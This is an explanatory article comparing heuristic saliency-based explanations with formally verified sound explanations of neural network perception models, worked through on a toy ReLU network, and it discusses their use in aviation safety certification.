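# Sound and heuristic explanations of neural network perception, and what safety certification needs from them

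## Perception networks, verifiers and the two kinds of explanation

A perception model is a neural network that turns sensor data, usually a camera image, into a label, a position or a set of boxes. Engineers can explain such a model's output for a given image in two ways. A heuristic explanation ranks or selects the pixels that seem to matter, without proof that the output depends on them as shown. A sound explanation selects pixels and comes with a proof that the output cannot change while those pixels keep their values and the others vary within stated limits.

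Suppose the applicant for a camera-based landing aid shows an assessor a photograph of a runway under a heat map, red along the runway edges and blue over the grass and sky. The map shows only that a scoring procedure, commonly a saliency method, gave the runway edges high scores in this one image. The assessor cannot infer that the grass is irrelevant, because the map does not show what happens to the output when the grass changes. Intuition is also a poor guide to which regions matter. *VeriX* (Wu, 2024) applied sound explanations to a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a wing-mounted camera, and found that the painted lines mattered, but so did a region at the bottom middle of the image that a person would probably have dismissed.

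The assessor's work is part of certification, in which an authority examines an applicant's evidence and decides whether a system is safe enough to enter service under declared conditions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) gives the target for transport-category aircraft as no more than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. Engineers can trace the behaviour of conventional software to a written requirement, but a network's behaviour comes from data, so in practice assurance often consists only of testing the network on images held out of training. A few thousand held-out images cannot by themselves support a claim about one failure in a billion hours, which is a large part of the case for proofs.

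### What the networks compute

A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and outputs the class with the highest score. A traffic-sign recogniser for German roads may choose among 43 classes. A regression network outputs numbers, such as the distance from the taxiway centreline in Wu's example. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a landing system in which a regression network outputs the image positions of the four runway corners, with an uncertainty for each prediction, and a separate component computes the aircraft's position and orientation from them. A detector outputs boxes around the objects it finds. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) points out that a runway detection error propagates down the pipeline and could compromise the whole landing guidance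 system.

It is obvious what counts as an unchanged output for a classifier, but for regression networks and object detectors it has to be defined. For regression, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) allows the output to move by at most a threshold δ. The choice is less settled for detectors. The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition includes a small version of the YOLO detector. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the property holds there if at least one box still finds the same object with enough confidence. That definition allows spurious boxes elsewhere in the image.

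Most of the networks discussed here alternate two operations. A layer forms weighted sums of its inputs, and each sum then passes through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit with a positive input is active and passes the value on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. If we knew in advance which units were active, the network would reduce to a single linear function, and questions about it would be easy to answer. Proving anything about a ReLU network is difficult almost entirely because we don't know which units will be active.

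### Local robustness

Write x for an image, as a list of pixel values, and y(x) for the class that the network assigns to it. The perturbation set C(x) contains the altered images that a guarantee is to cover. Most often it is every image in which no pixel has moved by more than ε:

C(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i }

The network is locally robust at x if

for every x′ in C(x): y(x′) = y(x).

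With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 1/255 lets each pixel change by up to one brightness level of an ordinary digital image. The set of allowed images is still infinite because the formula treats brightness as continuous, so sampling can't check every image in it. Sound explanations need a narrower set, in which some pixels are held fixed and only the others vary.

The formula is local, so it concerns only one image and its neighbourhood. A network that satisfies it for one runway photograph may fail it for the next frame from the same camera.

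Local robustness can be restated in terms of the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. The network is locally robust at x if the smallest margin anywhere in C(x) is positive.

A network small enough to check by hand makes the rest easier to follow. It has three inputs x1, x2 and x3, each between 0 and 1, and two classes, A and B:

h1 = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

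h2 = h3 = ReLU(x3)

m = 0.5 − h1 + 0.8·h2 − 0.7·h3

The output is class A if the margin m is positive and class B otherwise. At the input (1, 1, 1), the first unit is inactive and the other two output 1, so m = 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.6 and the class is A. Units h2 and h3 are deliberate duplicates, and this duplication causes problems discussed below.

### Three possible answers

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a perturbation set and returns "proved", "counterexample found" or "unknown". De Palma and Urban (2026) code these answers as 1, −1 and 0 in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*.

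On the example network, take the input (1, 1, 1) with ε = 0.2, so that each coordinate lies between 0.8 and 1. Then x1 + x2 is at least 1.6, h1 stays at zero, and the margin m is at least 0.58, so the verifier should return "proved". With ε = 0.8, the range also includes (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), where h1 = 0.6 and m = 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.02 = −0.08. The network assigns this point to class B, so the verifier can return it as a counterexample.

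Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, as the competition's organisers do. A result of "proved" is harder to check because it is a claim about infinitely many inputs, so the assessor has to consider how the program reached it.

A sound verifier returns "proved" only when the property holds. A complete verifier, given enough time, always returns either "proved" or "counterexample found". Neither guarantee implies the other. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but incomplete, and one that always returned "proved" would be complete but unsound.

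*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, by the team that built it. The team calls PyRAT "correct" because its bounds always enclose the true outputs, and complete for ReLU networks because it always reaches true or false given enough time. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, aims only for correctness. It searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property by bounding the outputs, first with a basic method and then with an optimised version of it. If these steps don't settle the query, it returns "unknown". According to Ladner and colleagues, SuperSimple settled 1,551 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, against 3,164 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. Simple methods are therefore enough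 for a fair share of the benchmark queries, and more complex methods are useful for the rest.

SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, samples the perturbation set, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports that the property holds if the resulting range contains no violation. Its developers call these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound" because a search can miss the worst point. A "proved" verdict from SobolBox therefore gives an assessor test evidence, which may be strong.

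The competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 points for an incorrect result.

### Interval bounds

The simplest sound way to bound a margin is to propagate intervals through the network, starting with one for each input. The lower bound of each weighted sum uses the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight, and the upper bound does the reverse. ReLU then replaces any negative endpoint with zero. These steps repeat layer by layer up to the output.

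Bassan and colleagues work through a toy classifier with three inputs at the point (0, 1, 1). They fix the second and third inputs at 1 and let the first range over [0, 1]. One hidden unit weights its inputs by 2, 2 and 1, so its value ranges from 0·2 + 1·2 + 1·1 = 3 to 1·2 + 1·2 + 1·1 = 5. After the output layer, class 1 scores between 15 and 22 and class 2 between 46 and 55. The ranges do not overlap, which proves that class 2 scores higher whatever the first input is. The bounds are exact here because all the weights are positive, so every unit reaches its lowest value at the same value of the first input.

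If x1 and x2 are fixed at 1 in the example network and only x3 varies over [0, 1], the first unit is always inactive. Since x3 is never negative, h2 and h3 both equal x3, and m = 0.5 + 0.8·x3 − 0.7·x3 = 0.5 + 0.1·x3. The true minimum of m is 0.5, at x3 = 0, so the class never changes.

Interval bounds do not capture this. They give h2 and h3 each the range [0, 1], and the lower bound on the margin uses the worst end of each range: 0.5 + 0.8·0 − 0.7·1 = −0.2. This assumes h2 is 0 while h3 is 1, but no input produces that pair. The bound is valid, since the margin never falls below −0.2, but it is too loose to prove the property. A verifier that relies on it alone cannot return "proved", and it cannot return a counterexample because none exists, so it must return "unknown". Such a verifier is sound but incomplete, and its "unknown" here is due to the crude bound, not a weakness in the network.

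### Branch-and-bound

The leading tools use two remedies. The first is a tighter bound. Linear bound propagation, the method behind the CROWN family of verifiers, carries linear functions of the inputs through the layers, whereas interval arithmetic carries only two numbers. In the example, the terms 0.8·x3 and −0.7·x3 then appear in the same expression and combine to 0.1·x3, so the bound is exactly 0.5.

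The other remedy is to divide the query. Branch-and-bound, as De Palma and Urban describe it, keeps a list of unresolved subproblems that at first contains only the original query. The program takes a subproblem from the list and looks for a counterexample. If it finds one, the whole run ends. If not, it computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the subproblem is resolved. Otherwise, the program splits it in two and adds both halves to the list. When the list is empty, the program returns "proved".

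Splitting the range of x3 once, at 0.5, is enough to resolve the unresolved query above, even with plain interval bounds. For x3 in [0, 0.5], the lower bound is 0.5 + 0 − 0.35 = 0.15. For x3 in [0.5, 1], it is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.2. Both are positive, so the class is A throughout.

Cutting input ranges like this works well with few inputs, but with thousands of pixels there are too many ranges to cut. Verifiers for image networks mostly split on the ReLU units instead, treating a chosen unit as active in one branch and inactive in the other. In the worst case, they split until every unit is fixed in every branch. The network is then linear in each branch, so a linear program (an optimisation problem that can be solved efficiently) gives the exact answer, which makes the method complete. This exact step is necessary because interval bounds can fail even when every unit is fixed, as in the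 x3 query, where none of the three units can switch.

Ladner and colleagues report that the best performers in 2026, as in the year before, combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch-and-bound.

### Why some queries never finish

A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex*, which presents an early verifier for ReLU networks, that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly check a short certificate that a counterexample exists, but no known method of finding one avoids exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that any method can.

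The claim was right but the proof had holes, which Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired. Katz and colleagues had taken the counterexample itself as the certificate without showing that its numbers stay reasonably short. Sälzer and Lange use the pattern of active units, after which only a linear program remains to solve. It follows that the problem becomes tractable if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit. For the hardness half, both papers translate logical formulas into networks, with inputs standing for true (1) and false (0). The original construction had a component meant to rule out inputs in between, and in fact it ruled out nothing. The replacement computes

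z = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Hardness survives even for networks with a single layer, so a simpler architecture offers no escape.

Verification can take much less work than the worst case. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied have 300 ReLU units each, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable on/off patterns, but Reluplex still proved several properties of them because most units never needed a case split. However, those networks have only five inputs and far fewer units than some image classifiers. The handwritten-digit classifier that De Palma and Urban use as an illustration has roughly 230,000 ReLU units.

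Ladner and colleagues recently reported results for 60,000 robustness queries on six classifiers of small photographs. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, the verifier α,β-CROWN reached no answer on 2,994 of them, about 5 per cent. The share ranged from 1.3 per cent for one network to 14.3 per cent for another. These networks had been trained for certified robustness, so an ordinary perception model of the same size would probably leave more queries unanswered.

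When a verifier times out, the assessor cannot tell whether the network has the property being checked. Running time is a bigger problem for sound explanations than for a single robustness check, because the standard procedure runs a separate verifier query for each feature. Explaining one 48 by 48 pixel image of a traffic sign therefore takes 2,304 queries.

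## Saliency maps and other heuristic explanations

A heuristic explanation needs no verifier queries. It can take as little as one forward and one backward pass through the network, and it works on networks of any size. Most of these methods also have exact mathematical properties, but those properties rarely concern how the output behaves when the image changes, which is what an assessor wants to know.

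### Plain gradients

The simplest saliency map colours each pixel by the gradient of a class score f, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter:

gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

One backward pass gives all the gradients at once. They describe the effect of a small change v to the image through a first-order Taylor approximation, which *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives as the basis for such maps:

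f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + g₁v₁ + … + gₙvₙ

In a ReLU network the approximation is exact until some unit switches on or off. Beyond that point it guarantees nothing.

At the input (1, 1, 1) of the example network, h1 is inactive, so small changes to x1 or x2 don't affect the margin. A small change to x3 changes the margin by 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 per unit. The gradient is therefore (0, 0, 0.1), and the map marks only x3. But if x3 stays at 1 while x1 and x2 both drop to 0, h1 rises to 1, the margin becomes 0.5 − 1 + 0.8 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the class flips to B. The gradient correctly describes the network for every input with x1 + x2 ≥ 1, but (0, 0, 1) lies outside that region.

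*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-input example of the same failure. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

A tidy map is not a strong reason to trust an explanation either. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that ordinary networks tend to produce unstructured gradient maps that barely relate to the image, while networks trained to resist small perturbations produce much clearer ones.

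### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a remedy for flat regions, which is to add up gradients along a path. The user picks a baseline b that stands for the absence of a signal, usually a black image, and the program evaluates the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the straight line from b to x. The score of pixel i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα.

The method has a property called completeness: the scores of all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(b).

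With (0, 0, 0) as the baseline, the example network starts from a margin of −0.5. h1 is active for the first half of the path, where the margin rises one for one with x1 and with x2, and inactive for the second half, where neither input affects the margin. x1 and x2 therefore score 0.5 each, and x3 scores 0.1. The scores sum to 1.1, the difference between 0.6 and −0.5, as completeness requires.

This ranking is better than the gradient's because x1 and x2 are the inputs that can flip the class. It still proves nothing about other input values. If x1 alone drops from 1 to 0, with x2 and x3 still at 1, the margin does not change, so the score of 0.5 is not the effect of changing x1. The three scores also don't show which inputs must stay fixed to keep the class at A.

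The scores also depend on the baseline. With (1, 1, 0) as the baseline, they become (0, 0, 0.1), the same as the plain gradient. With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − bᵢ gives every black pixel a score of zero, however the network uses it. This is a drawback for an image in which dark asphalt may matter.

Defenders of integrated gradients can cite uniqueness theorems. Sundararajan and colleagues show that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the straight line always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives the method from other sets of axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that these results strengthen the case, but objects that each of them fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The mathematics comes from economics,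 where it is used to divide the cost of a joint project among the participants, and dividing one score fairly among features does not predict how the network will behave on the next image.

### Grad-CAM

Most image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the picture and produce feature maps, coarse grids that record where each learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, build the heat map from the last of these layers instead of from the pixels. For a class score y and feature maps A¹ to Aᴷ, each with Z cells, the method computes

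αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ and then L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

The program weights each feature map by the average gradient over that map, adds up the weighted maps, and applies a ReLU to remove regions that count against the class. For VGG-16, a standard classifier, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which the program stretches over the photograph. The computation takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

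Whether the formula breaks down the class score exactly depends on the architecture. In networks that average each feature map and feed the averages straight into a linear output layer, the weights αₖ match the output layer's weights up to a constant factor. The cell values before the final ReLU therefore sum to the class score, apart from scale and any constant term. In other networks, the weights are gradients at a single input, averaged over the grid, and they support no exact statement about the score.

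To measure how faithful Grad-CAM maps are, Selvaraju and colleagues covered one patch at a time in each of 2,510 photographs and recorded how much the class score changed. The maps agreed only weakly with these changes, with a rank correlation of 0.254. The correlation for Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, was even lower, at 0.168.

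Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network output "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the animals, which they present as robustness. An assessor might see it less favourably, because the "dog" map looked right while the network gave "dog" a probability of about 10⁻²⁰.

### LIME, SHAP and Anchors

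Three other methods need no access to the inside of the network. They change the input, record the outputs and summarise the results.

LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. For an image, the program cuts the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches, queries the network on each altered image, and looks for the linear model g that minimises

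Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

Here z is an altered image, z′ lists which patches remain in it, πₓ(z) gives more weight to images closer to the original, and Ω limits the number of patches in the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, report that one explanation of Google's Inception network took about ten minutes to produce. The method finds an approximate best fit to the samples and can report how good that fit is. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where the network is strongly non-linear. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that random sampling also makes the explanation uncertain.

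If "greyed out" means 0 and all eight combinations have equal weight, least squares on the example network gives −0.25 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.1·x3. The ranking is sensible, but the fitted value differs from the true margin by 0.25 at all eight points.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, approximates the Shapley value from game theory. Start with every feature at a baseline value, switch the features to their real values one at a time, and note how much the output changes when feature i switches. The Shapley value φᵢ is the average of that change over all possible orders:

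φᵢ = average over orders of [ v(features before i, plus i) − v(features before i) ],

where v(S) is the mean output when the features in S have their real values and the rest come from the baseline. The scores add up to the output minus its average over the baseline. On the example network with a zero baseline, x1 raises the margin by 1 if it switches before x2 and by nothing if it switches after, so the result is again (0.5, 0.5, 0.1).

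SHAP and Integrated Gradients do not always agree. For f = min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, while the Shapley value splits it equally, and they call a preference for either "somewhat subjective". They also note that Shapley values take a lot of computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and evaluating a single order of adding them takes 10,000 calls to the network, so practical versions sample or block out whole groups of pixels. Even an exact Shapley value is an average, so it may not reveal a single combination of pixels that flips the class.

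Anchors comes closest to the form of a sound explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a rule, such as "these patches stay as they are", that is locally sufficient for the prediction. A rule qualifies if its precision reaches a threshold τ:

P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies the rule ) ≥ τ

The program adds conditions to candidate rules one at a time and samples altered inputs until it establishes with high confidence that a rule meets the threshold. In a user study, people who saw such rules predicted the model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely, and with less effort, than people who saw linear explanations or none. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, lists the heavy sampling as a limitation, along with the risk that no rule meets a strict threshold.

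Suppose Anchors tests the rule "x3 = 1" on the example network by drawing x1 and x2 uniformly from [0, 1]. The class is B only when x1 + x2 ≤ 0.4, which covers 8 per cent of the unit square. The rule's precision is therefore 92 per cent, so Anchors accepts it at a threshold of 90 per cent, even though (0, 0, 1) is a counterexample.

### Tests with randomised networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random numbers in steps, starting from the output layer. The classifiers included Inception v3 for everyday photographs (17 steps) and smaller networks for digits and clothing. After each step they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same when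 the weights are randomised cannot be evidence of what the trained network learned.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the weights were randomized, as they should. Guided Backpropagation did not change however many layers were randomized, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had random weights, but the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline remained because Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradients by xᵢ − bᵢ, which keeps the image visible in the map whatever the gradients are.

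In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to more than 95 per cent accuracy on them, which the networks could reach only by memorising them. The Integrated Gradients maps of these networks still showed the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

These results cast doubt on an earlier experiment. Selvaraju and colleagues asked 54 online workers to compare maps from VGG-16 and AlexNet, a less accurate network, on images that both classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers favoured VGG-16 by 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Neither kind of map depends much on the weights, so the workers may have been reacting to the difference in architecture.

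Later work has partly confirmed the sanity checks but also found limits to them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test and again found that the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients was near zero after the last layer was randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. On tasks designed so that only one object in the image determined the label, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the tests to object detectors, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the weight test to support the maps of a newer type of network.

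Passing is weak evidence in any case. The plain gradient passes, and on the example network it marks only x3.

### Changing the map without changing the prediction

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani and colleagues looked for small perturbations that change the saliency map as much as possible without changing the predicted label. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) reproduces their main illustration, which covers plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a related method called DeepLIFT. With a perturbation limit of 8, presumably brightness levels out of 255, all three maps shifted to parts of the image that a person would consider irrelevant. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski and colleagues used hardly visible perturbations to make the map match an arbitrary target image, while keeping all the class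 probabilities nearly the same. They also derived a limit on the manipulation that grows with the curvature of the network's output surface, so a smoother network should be harder to manipulate.

Many later citations omit Ghorbani and colleagues' caveat that both maps may be correct. A gradient map measures sensitivity at one exact input, and the perturbation changes that input. On this reading, the experiments show that the network's gradients change quickly from one image to the next. This is still a problem for an assessor who has a map for one runway photograph and wants to know about the next frame.

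A developer can also change the network instead of the image. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) relies on a theorem from differential geometry: if a function's values are fixed on the surface where realistic data lie, its slopes at right angles to that surface can still take any value. In the example network, if x1 and x2 are equal in all real data, adding 5·x1 − 5·x2 to the margin changes no real prediction, but the gradient at (1, 1, 1) becomes (5, −5, 0.1) and x3 nearly disappears from the map.

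LIME and SHAP are open to a similar trick, because the altered inputs they use often look unlike real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built biased classifiers whose explanations did not reveal the bias. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. Few applicants for certification are likely to build a network to deceive the authority, but the same difference between a network's behaviour on real data and its behaviour elsewhere can arise unintentionally, because training does little to constrain behaviour away from the training data.

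### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that part of the problem has no fix. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and also linear, which means that when the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both qualify. A user sees only the scores and has to decide which of two descriptions fits the network near the input, for example "the output rises with this feature" or "the output falls". Sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed probabilities of getting it right when one description or the other is true. The theorem states that

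specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

and a coin toss does equally well.

A function of one input shows why. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0). The function f(x) = x scores 1. A function that starts at 0, climbs to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and falls to 1 at x = 1 also scores 1, even though it is falling at the input while f(x) = x is rising. The general proof changes functions in the same way outside the neighbourhood of interest, and ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent the resulting functions.

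Training might never produce such contrived functions, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, moved single features by up to 10 per cent of their range, and compared the real effect with what the scores implied. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests treated single pixels as features and left out Grad-CAM, so they do not show how well maps of whole regions would perform.

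The paper also reports positive results. In a small enough neighbourhood, the plain gradient reliably identifies whether the output is sensitive to a feature. For larger neighbourhoods, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the network directly. For example, about 20,000 evaluations can test whether a ten-pixel watermark affects a network whose output never changes faster than its input. If a 5 per cent change in those pixels changes the output by more than 1 per cent, the test detects it at least 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and the test still misses some effects. A verifier, when it finishes, answers the same kind of question without missing any.

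More recent papers extend the negative results. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that standard attribution fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for whole groups of features can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be both faithful to each network and the same across networks that perform equally well. For example, if two neighbouring pixels are always equal in the data, one training run may yield a network that uses the left pixel and another a network that uses the right, so a faithful ranking has to reverse between runs. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified the argument. That rules out gaps of the kind found in the Reluplex proof, but whether the assumptions fit a given perception model is still a matter of judgement. *Data geometry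 preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) likewise finds that explanations may not be interchangeable between models with similar performance, and recommends that developers report the modelling choices behind their explanations.

### Finding faults in training data

The best evidence for heuristic explanations comes from a more modest use, helping people spot a flawed classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing LIME explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

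Selvaraju and colleagues report a fault that nobody had planted. They trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses on 250 search-engine images of each, and it reached only 82 per cent accuracy on the test set. The Grad-CAM maps showed high scores on faces and hairstyles. A count of the images then showed that 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, accuracy rose to 90 per cent. No proof could have been ready as quickly, and none was necessary, because the maps were needed only as a hint about where to look, and the count and the retraining supplied the evidence.

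## What a sound explanation guarantees

An assessor who asks whether the grass beside a runway can change a network's output needs an answer that covers every altered image, including those nobody has tested. A sound explanation guarantees that if the pixels it includes stay fixed, no change to the pixels it leaves out can change the output.

### The definition

Let S be a set of features of the input x. S is a sound explanation of the output if

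for every input x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S: y(x′) = y(x).

The features outside S may take any value in their range, so a free pixel can go from black to white. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, reached this definition by asking which features, once fixed, let us "arbitrarily toggle the values of other features" and still get the same decision. One of their example classifiers decides university admission from four yes-or-no facts: work experience, first application, a passed entrance exam and good grades. For a student for whom all four are true, work experience and good grades form a sound explanation, because the classifier admits every student who has both.

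The literature has several names for this idea. Shih and colleagues use "prime-implicant explanation", from the logical term for a combination of feature values that forces a class and in which every value is needed to force it. A prime implicant describes the whole classifier, and *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) reserves "abductive explanation" for a prime implicant that is true of the input in question. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, applied abductive explanations to neural networks by translating each network into constraints for a solver. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) uses the term "sufficient reason". All these names imply that no feature in the set is redundant, which the definition above does not yet require.

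Full-range changes are a severe test for images, because they include pictures in which random noise or a second runway has replaced the grass. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, generalised the definition by limiting the changes to a distance ε:

for every x′ in C(x) with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S: y(x′) = y(x).

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, setting ε = 1 restores the full-range version. The limit can greatly affect how many inputs a sound explanation must fix. In one of their examples, the class is 1 when x1 is between 0 and 2 and 4·x1 is at least x2 + x3. Without a limit, a large enough change to any single input at (1, 1, 1) flips the class, so a sound explanation must fix all three. If the changes can total at most 1, fixing x1 is enough.

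The second formula is the local robustness formula with one extra condition. Checking whether S is sound therefore means proving local robustness on the features left out of S, which any verifier that lets the user fix some inputs at their values can attempt. Huang and Marques-Silva used an existing verifier in this way to explain the 300-unit collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues had studied. Earlier methods for full-range explanations had stopped at about 20 units. According to *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), computing an explanation within a distance limit is as hard as deciding robustness, apart from the number of features.

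Soundness does not depend on whether the output is correct. Wu's procedure explains both correct and incorrect predictions, so for a misread speed-limit sign it marks pixels that are enough to keep the prediction wrong. The guarantee also requires the pixels in S to stay exactly the same. Nearly every pixel changes slightly from one camera frame to the next, so the proof does not carry over to the next frame.

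### The deletion algorithm

The standard way to find S starts with every feature fixed, which is trivially sound, and then frees features one at a time. For each feature, the program runs the verifier to check whether the class can change when that feature varies together with those already free. If the verifier proves that the class cannot change, the feature stays free. If it finds a counterexample, the program fixes the feature again.

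Take the example network at (1, 1, 1), let each free input range over [0, 1], and test the inputs in the order x3, x1, x2:

| Input tested | Free during the check | Smallest margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | x3 | 0.5 | x3 stays free |
| x1 | x1, x3 | 0.5 | x1 stays free |
| x2 | x1, x2, x3 | −0.5 | x2 is fixed again |

The explanation is {x2}. While x2 = 1, the unit h1 stays inactive whatever x1 is, and x3 can only move the margin between 0.5 and 0.6. The order x3, x2, x1 gives {x1} for the same reason. Neither set contains x3, the only input that the gradient map marked. The set {x3} is not sound, as the earlier counterexample (0, 0, 1) shows.

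The program needs to test each feature only once. If freeing a feature allows a counterexample, the program fixes that feature again. Freeing other features later only adds to the allowed inputs, so the same counterexample would make a second test fail too. The final set is therefore minimal, meaning that dropping any feature from it would lose the guarantee.

This argument assumes a verifier that always reaches an answer. With interval bounds alone, the first check, on x3, is the query that returned "unknown" earlier, so the program must keep x3 fixed to stay sound. It then frees x1, because the lower bound on the margin is 0.6, but keeps x2 fixed, because (0, 0, 1) is a genuine counterexample. The resulting set, {x2, x3}, is sound but not minimal, since it includes x3 only because the bounds were too loose.

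A sound verifier is therefore enough to guarantee a sound explanation, but guaranteeing a minimal one also requires the verifier to be complete. Wu proves both statements for VeriX. Huang and Marques-Silva treat a time-out just like "unknown", but they define the terms differently. They call a tool "sound" if its counterexamples are genuine and "complete" if it never misses a counterexample, so in their terms a sound explanation depends on a complete tool.

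An unsound verifier does more damage. If it wrongly returns "proved" even once, a feature that should be fixed stays free, and later correct answers cannot repair the set.

### Empty explanations, whole-image explanations and ε

With smaller changes, the example network may need no fixed inputs. If every input can fall from 1 to 1 − ε and ε is at least 0.5, the smallest margin is

0.5 − (2ε − 1) + 0.1·(1 − ε) = 1.6 − 2.1ε,

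which is positive as long as ε is below about 0.76. For any such ε, the deletion algorithm frees all three inputs and returns the empty set.

An empty explanation is the best result for an assessor, because it proves local robustness for the whole image. No pixel has to keep its exact value, so the proof also covers the next camera frame if that frame lies within ε of the first. Wu does not consider an empty explanation valid and suggests a larger ε, which suits a user who wants to see which pixels matter.

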